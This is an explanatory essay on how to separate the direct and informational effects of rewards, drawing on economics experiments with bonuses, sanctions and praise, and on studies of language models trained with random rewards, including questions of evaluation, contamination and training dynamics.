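An experimenter who can't remove the information from a reward can try to measure the information's effect by giving the same reward in two conditions. In one, a coin toss decides who gets it. In the other, someone who knows more about the task than the recipient does makes the decision, and the recipient knows this. A bonus decided by a coin toss is still worth having but carries no information about the task, so any change it produces comes from the reward itself and is called the direct effect. A bonus chosen by an informed person also has an informational effect, which comes from what the recipient infers. The difference between the two conditions is an estimate of the informational effect.

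Suppose some workers are offered a bonus for taking on a project, and these percentages accept:

| Who decides on the bonus | Accept without a bonus | Accept with a bonus | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A coin | 50% | 80% | 30 points |
| A manager who knows the project | 60% | 70% | 10 points |

The direct effect is 30 points and the informational effect is −20 points. Half of the informational effect occurs because the manager's bonus discourages workers (70% accept instead of 80%), and half because the absence of a bonus encourages them (60% instead of 50%). An experimenter who looked only at workers with a bonus would miss the second half.

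The subtraction works only if the reward is worth the same in both conditions. This is roughly true of money, since ten pounds buys the same amount whether a manager or a coin toss awards it. But a worker may feel grateful to a manager and not to a coin, so some experimenters replace the coin toss with a manager who knows nothing about the project.

### Controlling and informational rewards

In 1971 Edward Deci paid students to solve interesting puzzles. Once he stopped paying, they spent less time on the puzzles than students he had never paid. In a 1973 study, four-year-olds who had been promised a reward for drawing with special markers later showed less interest in the markers, while an unexpected reward made no difference. Deci and Richard Ryan explained such findings by distinguishing a reward's controlling effect, which undermines people's sense that they are acting by choice, from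 its informational effect, which changes how competent they feel.

The controlling effect is not quite the same as the direct effect. A child may feel controlled because she infers that the adult doesn't trust her to draw without a reward, in which case the feeling comes partly from information. And the attraction of money is neither controlling nor informational.

These experiments also don't control what the recipient infers from the reward. In *Two experiments on the interaction of information, incentives and motivation*, the economist Anton Suvorov (2019) points out that the experimenter hands out the rewards and that her objectives are unclear to the participants. A student who wonders why someone is paying him to do a puzzle can come up with many answers.

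### A bonus as bad news

Bénabou and Tirole (2003), in *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivation*, gave the inference a precise form. In their model, a manager knows how costly a task will be for a worker, in effort or boredom. The worker has only a hint, perhaps from a friend who has tried something similar. The manager offers a bonus b, payable if the worker succeeds, and the worker takes on the task if

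θ(V + b) ≥ E[c | hint, b]

Here θ is the probability that his effort will succeed, V is what success is worth to him without the bonus, and the right-hand side is the cost he expects, given his hint and the bonus. The bonus has a direct effect on the left-hand side, because it makes the task pay better, and may have an informational effect on the right-hand side, by changing what he thinks the task will cost.

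Bénabou and Tirole prove that, in equilibrium, managers never offer less for a harder task than for an easier one. A manager who knows that the task is hard expects that the worker has received a discouraging hint, so she worries that he will refuse unless she pays him. The worker understands this and takes a large bonus as a sign that the task is unpleasant. He is still more likely to work with the bonus than without it, because otherwise she would not have offered it.

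Suvorov's slides give a numerical example in which a project is equally likely to be easy, costing the worker 15 points, or hard, costing him 45. Completing it earns the worker and the manager 30 points each. The worker gets a hint about the difficulty that is right three times in four. The manager knows the difficulty and can offer a bonus of 0 or 20 points, which she pays only if he does the work.

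In the equilibrium that Suvorov describes, the manager never offers a bonus on an easy project and offers one on two thirds of hard projects. A bonus therefore shows that the project is hard. The worker accepts anyway, because his payoff of 30 plus the bonus of 20 exceeds the cost of 45. Without a bonus, the probability that the project is easy rises from 50% to 75%. If the worker's hint was encouraging, he works. If it was discouraging, it cancels the evidence from the missing bonus and returns the probability to 50%. His expected cost is then 30, equal to his payoff, so he is indifferent and works one time in nine.

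The example also shows why records of bonuses and effort from an ordinary workplace can mislead. On hard projects, the bonus raises the chance that the worker makes the effort from 1/3 to 1. But hard projects, which often carry a bonus, and easy projects, which never do, both get done 7/9 of the time. An observer who compared the two kinds of project without knowing that they differed in difficulty would conclude that bonuses have no effect. Bénabou and Tirole warn that such a comparison can even make rewards seem to discourage effort, because managers offer them where people are least willing to work.

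### Two projects of equal difficulty

In *Bad News*, Bremzen, Khokhlova and colleagues (2015) tested the model with these numbers. Suvorov, one of the four researchers, reports that the participants were 156 students in Moscow, who played both manager and worker over many rounds with changing partners.

A bonus of 20 makes the work worthwhile even for a worker who is certain that the project is hard, so his willingness to do that project should not reveal whether he took the bonus as bad news. The experimenters therefore gave each worker a second project of his own, with the same cost and benefit but no bonus, and in which the manager had no stake. If he infers from the bonus that the work is hard, he should be less willing to do his own project, where no extra money makes up for it.

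In 20 rounds the manager knew the cost, and in 12 she didn't. The uninformed manager's bonus was worth the same to the worker but gave him no information about the difficulty. This control matters because a bonus on one project might affect effort on the other for reasons unrelated to information, such as the worker feeling that he had earned enough.

Informed managers offered the bonus on 80% of hard projects and 32% of easy ones. On the shared project, the bonus raised the share of workers who made the effort by about 64 percentage points among those with a discouraging hint. The increase was smaller among those with an encouraging hint, many of whom would have worked anyway. On the worker's own project, the same bonus lowered effort by about 23 points. When the manager was uninformed, the bonus had no significant effect on the worker's own project.

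Managers offered bonuses on easy projects much more often than the equilibrium predicts, so a bonus was weaker evidence of a hard project than it is in the theory. The table shows what a Bayesian worker should have concluded if he had known how often managers actually offered bonuses on each kind of project.

| Worker's hint | Bonus on the shared project | Probability that both projects are hard | Expected cost of his own project |
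|---|---|---|---|
| Encouraging | No | 9% | 17.7 |
| Encouraging | Yes | 45% | 28.6 |
| Discouraging | No | 47% | 29.1 |
| Discouraging | Yes | 88% | 41.5 |

A worker's own project brings in 30 points, so one who cared only about his average earnings should have turned it down only in the last row. Yet effort fell after a bonus whichever hint the worker had. Slight caution, rather than overreaction, could explain this, since a worker with an encouraging hint and a bonus could expect to gain only 1.4 points on average and had almost an even chance of losing 15.

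Workers took time to learn what the bonus signaled. In the groups for which Suvorov reports early and late rounds separately, the bonus lowered effort on the worker's own project by 6 points in the first ten rounds, too little to distinguish from zero, and by 34 points in the last ten. Participants saw the true cost after every round and also took turns as managers, so they had many chances to improve their models of the evaluator.

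How many participants drew the inference is less certain. The 2011 working-paper version of *Bad News* says that "most participants" correctly took high rewards as bad news, while the published abstract says only that participants did. The 23-point fall in average effort doesn't show what share did, because some workers may have drawn the right conclusion and still thought the project worth doing.

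### Imposed and chosen sanctions

People can learn bad news about others from a sanction. In *Sanctions that Signal* (Galbiati, Schlag and van der Weele, 2011), a working paper that became a 2013 article, two players each chose an effort between 110 and 170. Each received the lower of the two efforts, minus 0.85 times his own. Both do best if they both choose 170, earning 25.5 each, compared with 16.5 each if they both choose 110. But a player who chooses 170 while his partner chooses 110 loses 34.5.

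After one round, some pairs faced a sanction that took half a point from a player for every point his effort fell below 170. If a player thinks his partner will choose either 170 or 110, he should choose 170 without the sanction only if he is more than 85% sure that his partner will, but with it he needs to be only 35% sure. So the sanction makes high effort much less risky, provided it doesn't also destroy his confidence in his partner.

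The experimenters imposed the sanction on some pairs. In other groups, a third player, whose earnings rose with the lower of the two players' efforts, saw both first-round efforts and could pay 4 points to introduce the sanction. The two players had not seen each other's efforts. If the third player introduced the sanction, a player who had chosen a high effort could infer that his partner had probably chosen a low one, but a player who had chosen a low effort learned nothing about his partner, because his own choice was enough to explain the sanction.

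To measure beliefs, the researchers asked each player for a range in which he expected his partner's effort to fall. He earned money if he was right, and more if the range was narrow. The study had 243 participants, including the third players.

Among players who had made a high effort in the first round, imposed sanctions raised effort significantly more than chosen ones did. Chosen sanctions had no detectable effect on these players compared with no sanction. Players who had made a low effort raised it after both kinds of sanction, with no significant difference between the two. The informational account predicts this pattern. The evidence from beliefs is weaker. Players with high initial effort became more optimistic about their partners after imposed sanctions than after chosen ones, but the difference was only marginally significant, and no group had more than 21 observations.

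The players may have been wrong about what the sanctions meant. The lower effort in a pair had averaged 135 where the third player chose a sanction and 138 where she didn't, and Galbiati and colleagues found no significant sign that the third players had based their decisions on it. If the players were wrong, the cooperative ones lost confidence because of information that the sanctions didn't carry. They responded to their own beliefs about why the third player had chosen the sanction, just as a learner might respond to random praise that he believes is sincere.

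Resentment is another possible explanation, since a sanctioned player might make less effort in order to punish the third player. Galbiati and colleagues think this unlikely because only 2 of 58 sanctioned players chose an effort below the range they expected from their partner, as a retaliating player might.

Players could draw inferences even from the imposed sanction. Because both partners faced it, each had a reason to expect more effort from the other, which made his own high effort safer. The imposed condition therefore removes what a player could learn from someone's decision to punish, but its effect still combines the sanction itself with the player's belief about how his partner will respond to it.

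### The same message, read differently

A reward chosen by an informed person isn't always bad news. In *Incentive and Signaling Effects of Bonus Payments*, Deversi and Spantig (2026) ran an experiment with 47 managers and 401 employees of a large software company. Employees in groups of three decided how much of ten tokens to put into a common pot, which benefited everyone. A manager, who earned more when the pot was larger, could pay for a bonus for the highest contributor. Some managers first learned how much other employees had contributed in an earlier study. Their employees knew that the managers had this information but not what it was.

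When managers had no such information, the bonus raised the contributions that employees expected from others by 44% and actual contributions by 24%. If employees thought that informed managers used bonuses to deal with selfish staff, bonuses from those managers should have raised expectations less. Deversi and Spantig found no evidence of this. Employees thought that managers who expected a lot of cooperation were more likely to pay for a bonus. They seem to have interpreted the bonus as a reward for good behaviour, although a manager who wanted to maximise her own earnings would have paid for it only if she expected little cooperation.

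*Opening the Black Box* (Friehe, Hippel and Langenbach, 2026) found that people disagreed about what a sanction meant. One player in each group of three could take 1,500 points intended for charity. If he was caught, he lost the points and paid a sanction of between 100 and 1,900 points. He knew the size of the sanction but not the probability of being caught, which another player had set at one of five levels from 25% to 85%. In one condition, the computer drew the sanction at random. In the other two, a player chose it, and in one of these the same player also set the detection probability.

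The detection probability could determine whether taking the money was profitable. With a sanction of 1,300 and a 40% chance of being caught, taking the money earns 0.6 × 1,500 − 0.4 × 1,300, or 380 points on average. At the next level, 55%, it loses 40 on average. If a player could infer the chance of being caught from the size of the sanction, that would have helped them decide.

In an experiment with 675 participants, some set detection probabilities or sanctions, and others decided whether to take money. Higher sanctions tended to come with higher detection probabilities when a player chose the sanction, but not when the computer drew it. Yet in every condition, the players who could take the money expected about the same detection probability whatever the sanction was, even though the researchers paid them for accurate guesses.

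Those averages were flat even though participants disagreed a lot. In the condition where one player chose the sanction and another the detection probability, 36% of potential takers expected heavier sanctions to come with more detection, 31% expected less, and 25% expected no difference. The two larger groups drew opposite conclusions from the same sanction, and their expectations roughly cancelled out in the average. An experimenter who looked only at averages would think that people had inferred nothing from the sanction.

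Friehe and colleagues had each group play only once, so participants couldn't learn how enforcers behaved. At first, the Moscow students also showed little sign of reading the bonus as bad news. But lack of experience can't be the whole explanation, because Galbiati and colleagues' players also had no chance to learn from earlier sanctions. It may be easier to see that a sanction implies someone misbehaved than to work out how a stranger will trade off two kinds of enforcement. There is also little evidence about enforcers at the top of the range, since only 4 of the 151 sanctions players chose were for 1,900 points.

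Researchers can also do the reverse, keeping the message and removing the payoff. *Punishment*, which examined people's expectations about punishments that impose no loss, found that in some situations people even preferred these to punishments that do. They also expected learning to depend on how easily the wrongdoer could work out what the punishment was meant to communicate. People therefore seem to think that much of a punishment's effect comes from its message. Testing whether they are right would require studying people who receive the punishment.

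### From bonuses to praise

Bénabou and Tirole say that, with slight changes, the bonus in their model could stand for praise or friendliness, but the model relies on the bonus being expensive. In the numerical example, a manager with an easy project doesn't offer a bonus because she would probably be wasting 20 points. If the bonus cost her nothing, she would offer it on every project, and it would carry no information about difficulty. A reviewer can write "Good" with almost no effort, so there is no reason to expect praise to mark hard tasks in particular, unless she has another reason to use it sparingly, such as protecting a reputation for honesty.

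The subtraction is also less reliable for praise. A bonus of 20 points is worth 20 points whether or not the manager knows anything. Praise rewards the learner only through its tone and whatever she hopes will follow from it, and she may enjoy the tone more if she thinks the reviewer means it. Suppose a learner works 10 minutes longer after "Good" from someone who has read her code, and 4 minutes longer after "Good" from a lottery. The 6-minute difference may come from what she has inferred about the code, or from sincere approval being more pleasant than a randomly chosen word.

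It could help to add a third group of learners, who see their functions pass a complete set of tests before a reviewer who has read the code writes "Good". If they work 8 minutes longer than they would have without the comment, about 2 of the original 10 minutes may come from the news that the code works. Another 4 may come from the pleasant word alone, and the remaining 4 from the reviewer's sincerity and anything else she reveals about herself. This assumes that the effects add up, which they may not. A learner who is anxious about her code may enjoy praise more than one who already knows it works.

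Bremzen and colleagues' second project is also hard to reproduce with praise. They could attach the bonus to only one project, but an experimenter can't confine a good mood to one piece of work. If praise for one function makes a learner try harder on another, she may have inferred that her method works, or she may just be in a good mood. Their uninformed manager is easier to reproduce. An experimenter could ask a real person to choose a comment before seeing the code, and tell the learner this. The comment would still come from someone who wanted to be encouraging, but it would give the learner no information about her work.

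### Four ways to test praise

The table compares four designs that an experimenter might use to study the effect of praise on a learner's later work.

| Design | What it holds fixed | What the learner can still infer | What the experimenter may conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden random praise: a lottery picks "Good" or "Bad", and the learner thinks someone judged her work | The average quality of the work in the two groups | Everything she would infer from a real verdict | How believed praise and blame affect her, with direct and informational effects combined |
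| Announced random praise: she knows about the lottery | Her opinion of her work, if she believes the announcement | Something about the work if she has doubts, and something about whoever designed the program | How a pleasant or unpleasant word affects her when she thinks it is empty |
| Valence after the answer is known: she sees the test results, then a comment that approves or disapproves | Her belief about whether the work is correct | What the evaluator expected of her, and what the evaluator likes | How approval affects her once correctness is settled, including anything it reveals about the evaluator |
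| "Correct" against "Correct, brilliant" | The explicit verdict | How good the work is beyond being correct, and what the evaluator likes or expected | How warmer wording affects her when added to the same verdict |

Experiments that assign praise at random without telling learners are the easiest to misinterpret. Because of the random assignment, we can attribute any systematic difference between the groups to the feedback, but not specifically to its valence, since learners who believe the verdict also change their opinion of their code.

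Announcing that a sanction is random can fail to remove all its information, even when participants have no reason to suspect a trick. In Friehe and colleagues' random condition, 28% of potential takers expected the detection probability to rise with the randomly drawn sanction, and 35% expected it to fall. Some connection was possible, since the enforcer saw the sanction before choosing the detection probability. A random draw removes information about the past, but other people may still respond to the result, and the learner may change what she expects of them. If her boss could also see a program's random "Good", she might infer from it how the boss was going to treat her.

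Praise and blame are still not matched when the comment comes after the test results. "Good" about a function that passed its tests needs little explanation. "Bad" about the same function suggests that the reviewer cares about something the tests don't measure, such as clarity, and a sensible learner will try to find out what. If she then rewrites the function, she may be acting on that inference rather than on the unpleasantness of being blamed.

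### Matching the information

The last design in the table is an attempt at a matched-information comparison, in which two conditions give the learner the same information but differ in valence. This asks for less than a pure-valence condition, in which each message has to be as likely under one combination of facts as under any other. To match two messages, F₁ and F₂, the experimenter needs only

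P(F₁ | w) / P(F₂ | w) = k

for every combination w that the learner considers possible, where k is the same number each time. P(F₁) is then k times P(F₂), and Bayes' rule gives

P(w | F₁) / P(w | F₂) = k × P(F₂) / P(F₁) = 1

So the learner ends up with the same beliefs after either message, even if both have changed her mind a great deal.

Suppose a learner knows that a program says "Correct" 90% of the time when her function works and 10% of the time when it doesn't. She also knows that each time, it tosses a coin to decide whether to add "brilliant". "Correct" and "Correct, brilliant" then each have a probability of 0.45 if the function works and 0.05 if it doesn't. If she starts out 50% confident that it works, either message raises her confidence to 90%. Both messages carry information, but if she behaves differently after "Correct, brilliant", the difference can't come from what she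 has rationally inferred about her code.

A human reviewer is unlikely to add "brilliant" at random. Suppose a learner has submitted a short function and thinks the reviewer is equally likely to prefer short code or to have no preference. A reviewer who prefers short code adds "brilliant" to 60% of the short functions they call correct, and one with no preference adds it to 20%. The learner should be 75% sure that this reviewer prefers short code after "Correct, brilliant", but only 33% sure after plain "Correct". In both cases she might be 90% confident that her function works, but hearing "brilliant" gives her good reason to keep her next function short. An experimenter who had matched only the information about correctness would wrongly attribute this change in style to the warmth of the praise.

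The experimenter could keep the warmth of feedback from carrying information by announcing that a coin flip decides it, but the learner would then know that "brilliant" isn't a judgment of the work. The comparison would measure the effect of adding a flattering word to a real verdict, which may be smaller than the effect of a reviewer's sincere admiration. Making warmth less informative also makes it less like the praise that people usually get.

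If the warmth comes from a real reviewer, the experimenter has to check what learners believe by asking how likely their work is to be correct, how good it is, what the reviewer wants, and how able the reviewer thinks they are. As in Friehe and colleagues' experiment, equal average answers are not enough, because some learners may take "brilliant" as a compliment to their ability and others as a sign that the reviewer expected very little. The experimenter should compare the whole spread of answers and see whether learners who drew different conclusions also behaved differently.

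The lack of a significant difference in beliefs also does not show that they match. If learners' confidence typically varies by 20 percentage points around the average, the experimenter needs about 250 people in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 5 points. With 20 in each, she would usually miss it. She would do better to decide in advance how large a difference in belief could matter for the behaviour, and then collect enough answers to rule out anything larger.

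A difference in reported beliefs is also hard to interpret, because a good mood can raise a learner's confidence. This may be why people in Fogg and Nass's experiment rated their performance higher after compliments they knew to be empty. If learners who hear "brilliant" report more confidence, they may have inferred from the word that they did well, or the pleasure of hearing it may have influenced their answers. If the pleasure did influence them, an experimenter who statistically adjusted for confidence would remove part of the direct effect she was trying to measure.

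One way around this is to ask observers who aren't being praised. The experimenter could show them the code, the reviewer's past comments and one of the two messages, and pay them for accurate estimates of whether the code works and what the reviewer wants. If observers draw the same conclusions from "Correct" and "Correct, brilliant" but learners are more confident after the second, the extra confidence probably comes from being praised. The observers would need the same background knowledge as the learners, including how previous submissions had gone, since a learner who knows her reviewer well may notice something in "brilliant" that a stranger would miss.

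## Language models trained on random rewards

People who are told that praise is random may not believe it. Researchers who train language models can rule out a hidden link between reward and behavior more thoroughly, because they can have a random number generator set every reward and check in the code that nothing else affects it. Several groups have trained models this way, and some of the models got much better at mathematics.

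### Rewards for sampled answers

In the usual form of this training, the model writes several answers to the same question, and a program checks each one against an answer key. A correct answer earns a reward of 1 and an incorrect one earns 0. Much of this research uses a method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares the answers with one another. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) define the advantage of answer i as

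A_i = (r_i − m) / s

where r_i is its reward, and m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in its group.

Suppose only one of four answers is correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each of the others has −0.58. A training step then makes the words of the correct answer more likely and those of the others less likely. If all four answers earn the same reward, every advantage is zero, so constant rewards cancel here as they did in the formula for the best policy. This training differs from putting random feedback into a prompt because the reward is never part of the model's input.

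To make the rewards random, a researcher replaces the checking program with a coin toss for each answer, so a wrong answer is as likely to earn a reward as a right one.

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small open model specialised in mathematics, on random rewards. They report in *Spurious Rewards* that its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards. In an online summary, they add that rewarding incorrect answers also produced large gains. But those rewards depend on the answer key as much as rewards for correct answers do, so only the random rewards are uninformative.

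Other models benefited much less. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty rewards, reports that Llama and OLMo2 models gained little or got worse.

Some researchers doubt that the original gains were as large as they look. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared accuracy figures from *Spurious Rewards* and other papers with official or standardised results for the same models, and found discrepancies. If the way researchers prompt a model or read its answers makes its starting score artificially low, part of its later gain may be ability it already had. Chen and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Oertell and others, in which random rewards didn't consistently improve reasoning and sometimes made it worse.

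### Why the rewards carry no information about correctness

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, prove that random rewards give the training process no information about which answers are correct. Let X be a question, A the model's answer, and H everything that has happened in training so far. Let C record whether the answer is correct. The reward R is 1 with some fixed probability p, independently of X, A and H. Then

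I(R; C | H, X) = 0

where I is the mutual information between reward and correctness, given the question and the history. The reason is that C depends only on the question and the answer, and R is independent of both. A reward of 1 therefore has probability p whether the answer is right or wrong, which gives it a likelihood ratio of 1.

Correctness could still influence training in another way, for instance if a researcher stopped each run when the model's accuracy was high. Mao and colleagues therefore prove a second result about whole training runs. They compare two runs that start from the same model and use the same questions, the same random numbers for choosing words and the same coin tosses. One run has an accurate answer checker, and the other has a checker that reverses every verdict. Neither checker affects the rewards, the choice of questions or the decision to stop.

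Both runs start with the same model and use the same random numbers, so they produce the same answers at the first step. The coin tosses then give both the same rewards, which lead to the same adjustment. Both runs therefore begin the second step with the same model, and so on until training ends. Since this holds for every set of random draws, swapping the checker does not change the probability of any training run. For example, a model that scores 70% after training on random rewards would have been just as likely to result if the answer key had been entirely wrong.

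The theorem doesn't cover decisions that researchers made beforehand with access to the correct answers. Mao and colleagues chose some of their training settings after an exploratory sweep of 1,224 runs. The theorem also doesn't imply that the model stays the same.

### How coin tosses can change a model

Training on random rewards changes the model a little at each step unless all the rewards in the group happen to match. This happens even though every answer earns 0.5 on average and a constant reward leaves the best policy unchanged.

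Mao and colleagues show that when a fair coin decides the rewards, the basic training signal averages zero. For any set of answers, each pattern of rewards is as likely as its reverse, which pushes the model in the opposite direction. But these pushes can still change the model's average behaviour. Suppose a model has a useful habit, such as stopping once it has answered, that it follows 12% of the time. The logarithm of its odds of stopping is about −2. If a coin toss adds 1 to that logarithm or subtracts 1 from it, the model will stop either 27% or 5% of the time, an average of 16%. If it had started at 88%, the same coin toss would have lowered the average to 84%.

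Training on random rewards changes how often the model writes each text without giving it evidence for anything. Whether test scores rise or fall depends on which of the model's tendencies the training affects.

### Average runs and best runs

Mao and colleagues trained copies of OLMo-2, a 7-billion-parameter model whose developers have released many checkpoints, or versions saved during its original training. That training began with about 3.9 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), mostly from the web, and continued with "mid-training" on a more selective mixture that included arithmetic problems. The researchers generated 1,000 arithmetic word problems and set aside 200 for testing. Each run lasted 500 steps, and the model generated four answers per question.

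The table shows accuracy for five of the checkpoints, with the means calculated from the individual results. Four runs at each checkpoint used correct rewards and eight used random ones.

| Checkpoint | Before | Mean after correct rewards | Mean after random rewards | Best run with random rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of pre-training | 2.5% | 82.0% | 6.8% | 13.0% |
| 5 billion tokens into mid-training | 13.5% | 99.4% | 40.3% | 77.5% |
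| 13 billion | 19.0% | 99.4% | 7.3% | 20.0% |
| 21 billion | 26.0% | 99.5% | 39.3% | 89.5% |
| 50 billion | 20.5% | 99.4% | 13.8% | 23.5% |

Across the twelve mid-training checkpoints, the mean change after random rewards ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points, with an average gain of only 3.7 points. The best of the eight runs at each checkpoint gained 37.5 points on average.

The larger figure depends on information about correctness. The runs themselves received no such feedback, but someone then graded all eight models against the answer key and picked the best. Mao and colleagues prove that a choice among N runs can add at most log₂ N bits of information, or three bits for eight runs. Even one bit is enough to choose between an excellent model and a useless one. The mean gains are therefore the right measure of the effect of uninformative rewards. Even the mean gain of 26.8 needs some caution,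 since it is the largest of twelve means.

The results also depend on how the researchers marked the answers. Their main, lenient method accepted a number in any of several places. A stricter one required the final answer on a separate line, as the instruction had asked. Of the 96 mid-training runs with random rewards, 15 ended above 50% under lenient marking. All 15 fell below 50% under strict marking, and 11 scored zero. Some answers that failed strict marking were correct. In a related experiment, for example, the model worked out that someone who pays $84 for three pages at $8 each gets $60 in change, but it left out the required marker. Even so, the random rewards had not produced models that reliably did what the question asked.

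### The same answers and the same rewards

Better models may improve only because they write better answers, some of which are then rewarded by chance. To test this, Mao and colleagues took the checkpoint from the end of pre-training and the one from 5 billion tokens into mid-training. They had each checkpoint write a set of answers, then trained both checkpoints on each set. Within each pair of runs, both checkpoints received the same answers and the same random rewards. They did 16 runs for each combination of checkpoint and answer set.

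| Checkpoint that wrote the answers | Checkpoint trained on them | Mean gain | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | Earlier | 0.6 points | 9.5% |
| Earlier | Later | 4.5 points | 80.0% |
| Later | Earlier | 2.9 points | 14.0% |
| Later | Later | 13.7 points | 57.0% |

The later checkpoint gained more on average from either set of answers, so the quality of the answers can't be the whole explanation. But its advantage was inconsistent. With the later checkpoint's answers, it gained more in 11 of the 16 pairs, which could easily happen by chance. Only one of the researchers' six planned comparisons remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. When trained on the earlier checkpoint's answers, the later checkpoint changed more, counting both rises and falls.

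This result also depends on how answers are marked. The earlier checkpoint often answered a question and then invented another one, and a number in the invented question could be marked as the answer. When the researchers ignored everything from the invented question onward, the earlier checkpoint's starting accuracy rose from 2.5% to 41.5%, above the later one's 14.5%. Random rewards still affected the two checkpoints differently under this rule, lowering the earlier one's accuracy and raising the later one's to about 39%. But it is no longer clear that the checkpoint that improved was the stronger one before training.

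### Instructions without a question

In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the arithmetic questions used in training with random tokens. Half of the runs kept the surrounding instructions to solve the maths problem, show the reasoning and put the answer on a separate line. In the other half, the whole prompt was random tokens. All runs used random rewards and started from the checkpoint 50 billion tokens into mid-training, which had an initial accuracy of 20.5% on real arithmetic questions.

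With the instruction, the best of 32 runs reached 68.5% accuracy, but the mean fell to 17.5%. Four runs improved by more than 10 points, and eight ended at or below 5%. Without the instruction, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23% at every test. Half the runs with the instruction moved more than 10 points up or down, and none without it did, so the instruction made accuracy much less stable.

Two other models gave mixed results. Qwen2.5-7B's final accuracy ranged from 0% to 91.5% when the prompts included the instruction, and from 43% to 51% when they didn't. One Llama-3.1-8B run had 64% accuracy with the instruction, but the model's mean accuracy fell with or without it.

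The instruction plausibly leads the model to write something like a worked solution even when there is no problem to solve, so the random rewards would affect habits it also uses on real problems. However, the two kinds of prompt also differed in which random tokens they could contain, so the experiment doesn't fully isolate the instruction's effect.

### Four explanations

Shao and colleagues attribute the gains to clipping, a safeguard that limits how far a training step can change the probability of a token. With a typical limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 50% can rise to 60%, but one with a probability of 1% can rise only to 1.2%. They argue that this favours what the model already tends to do. Qwen2.5-Math often writes its reasoning as computer code, which seems to help it with mathematics.

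The evidence against clipping as the main cause is fairly strong. When Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards, clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens. Accuracy often rose without clipping and sometimes fell with it. They calculate that clipping contributed at most about a seventeenth as much to the training signal as the rest did. In one set of experiments by Mao and colleagues, clipping never occurred, yet 5 of 30 runs with random rewards gained more than 10 points. Clipping may still make training more stable. When Chen and colleagues trained a Llama model without it, accuracy rose from 65.6% to 76.6% in 100 steps, then dropped sharply when the updates grew out of control.

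The habit of writing code doesn't explain every gain either. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that uninformative or misleading rewards helped a Llama model on two kinds of logic puzzle, although the model almost never wrote code before or after training.

Another possibility is contamination, where a model has seen the test questions during its original training. Random rewards might then help it recall memorised answers. Gupta and Joshi report figures suggesting that this is a serious concern for MATH-500. Given part of a question, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete it 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. Mao and colleagues describe a study by Wu and others that tested Qwen2.5 on newly generated calculations. Correct rewards improved its performance, but random ones did not.

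Contamination may therefore explain much of the original result, but it can't easily explain gains on the arithmetic problems that Mao and colleagues generated themselves. OLMo-2 was trained on similar problems in mid-training, which may have taught it the procedure, but that is different from remembering the answers. Chen and colleagues offer a weaker counterexample. They found gains in a version of Llama that had been trained on a stronger model's answers, but they note that both the original Llama and the stronger model show signs of prior exposure to MATH-500.

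Chen and colleagues' own explanation is that stronger models benefit more because they write fewer wrong answers for the coin to reward. Suppose n of G answers are correct. If we subtract the group's mean from each reward, accurate rewards would give the correct answers a combined total of

n(1 − n/G)

Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0. If 12 of 16 answers are correct, each correct answer scores 0.25 above the average, for a total of 3. Under random rewards that total is zero on average, so the correct answers lose 3. Chen and colleagues call this loss "damage" and point out that it shrinks as a model goes from getting half its answers right to getting nearly all of them right.

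This helps explain why strong models are more stable under random rewards, but not why they improve. The average damage equals everything that accurate rewards would have contributed, so random rewards don't favour correct answers. The formula also gives a damage of 3 when only 4 of the 16 answers are correct. Chen and colleagues reply partly by separating two kinds of error. For a strong model, more of the damage comes from correct answers that go unrewarded and less from wrong answers that are rewarded.

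Their experiments fit the general idea. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved on easier training questions but showed no steady trend on harder ones, while two stronger models made early gains on the harder ones. A smaller Qwen-Math model also gained less than the 7B model. The Llama model in *Mirage or Method?* gained on only some tasks, as one would expect if strength at the particular task matters. But the experiment with identical answers shows that something besides the number of wrong answers affects the outcome.

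Mao and colleagues suggest looking at reachability, the highest average performance a model can reach under specified training conditions. They think some models have knowledge that they don't yet use reliably, and that even training on random rewards can make it more accessible. In terms of usable information, the question already determines the answer, and training helps the model extract it. As evidence, they point out that random rewards generally did little for checkpoints from before mid-training, even at the stage when correct rewards had become very effective. They saw a similar order in OLMo-3, where four of eight runs from a late mid-training checkpoint gained more than 10 points. In SmolLM2, a smaller model, only correct rewards ever worked.

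Reachability is more useful as a measurement than as an explanation, since knowing that a model could reach a higher score doesn't explain what changed inside it when it improved. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that the change might be superficial, such as a better way of choosing words. This is quite plausible given the marking results, because a model can gain a lot of points by stopping at the right place. Contamination probably accounts for part of the gains on MATH-500, and changes in the models' existing behavior for at least some of the rest, but no single mechanism yet explains the whole pattern.

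### Change without a response to approval

Random rewards come close to a pure-valence condition, because each answer receives something like approval or disapproval that carries no information about whether the answer is correct. Even so, an improvement under random rewards is not necessarily an effect of valence.

If a researcher swapped every 1 and 0 in the coin-toss rewards, the average gain across runs would be the same. Particular runs would turn out differently, because a reward of 1 makes an answer more likely and a 0 makes it less likely. But the swapped rewards are also fair coin tosses, so each possible run would be as probable as before. The researcher couldn't increase the effect by giving every answer a 1, because constant rewards cancel out. The model also can't have improved by learning to collect more reward, since every way of answering gets 0.5 on average.

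Likewise, people who write better code after a week of random praise may have improved through practice, or because the comments reminded them to check their work. To separate these effects from that of the praise, an experimenter needs one group that does the same work without praise and another that receives random blame. In Mao and colleagues' experiments, the prompts made only of random tokens served a similar purpose by showing that random rewards alone were not enough to produce large changes.

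An experimenter must also make sure that the rewards are truly random, because training can make use of very weak information. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of questions. If half of all answers are correct, each reward then carries only about 0.03 bits of information about whether the answer is right. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.82% to 72.02% on MATH-500, compared with 75.85% when all the rewards were accurate. With half of the rewards reversed, it learned nothing. So if supposedly random rewards agreed with the answer key 60% of the time, an experimenter could mistake the effect of that information for a powerful effect of approval.

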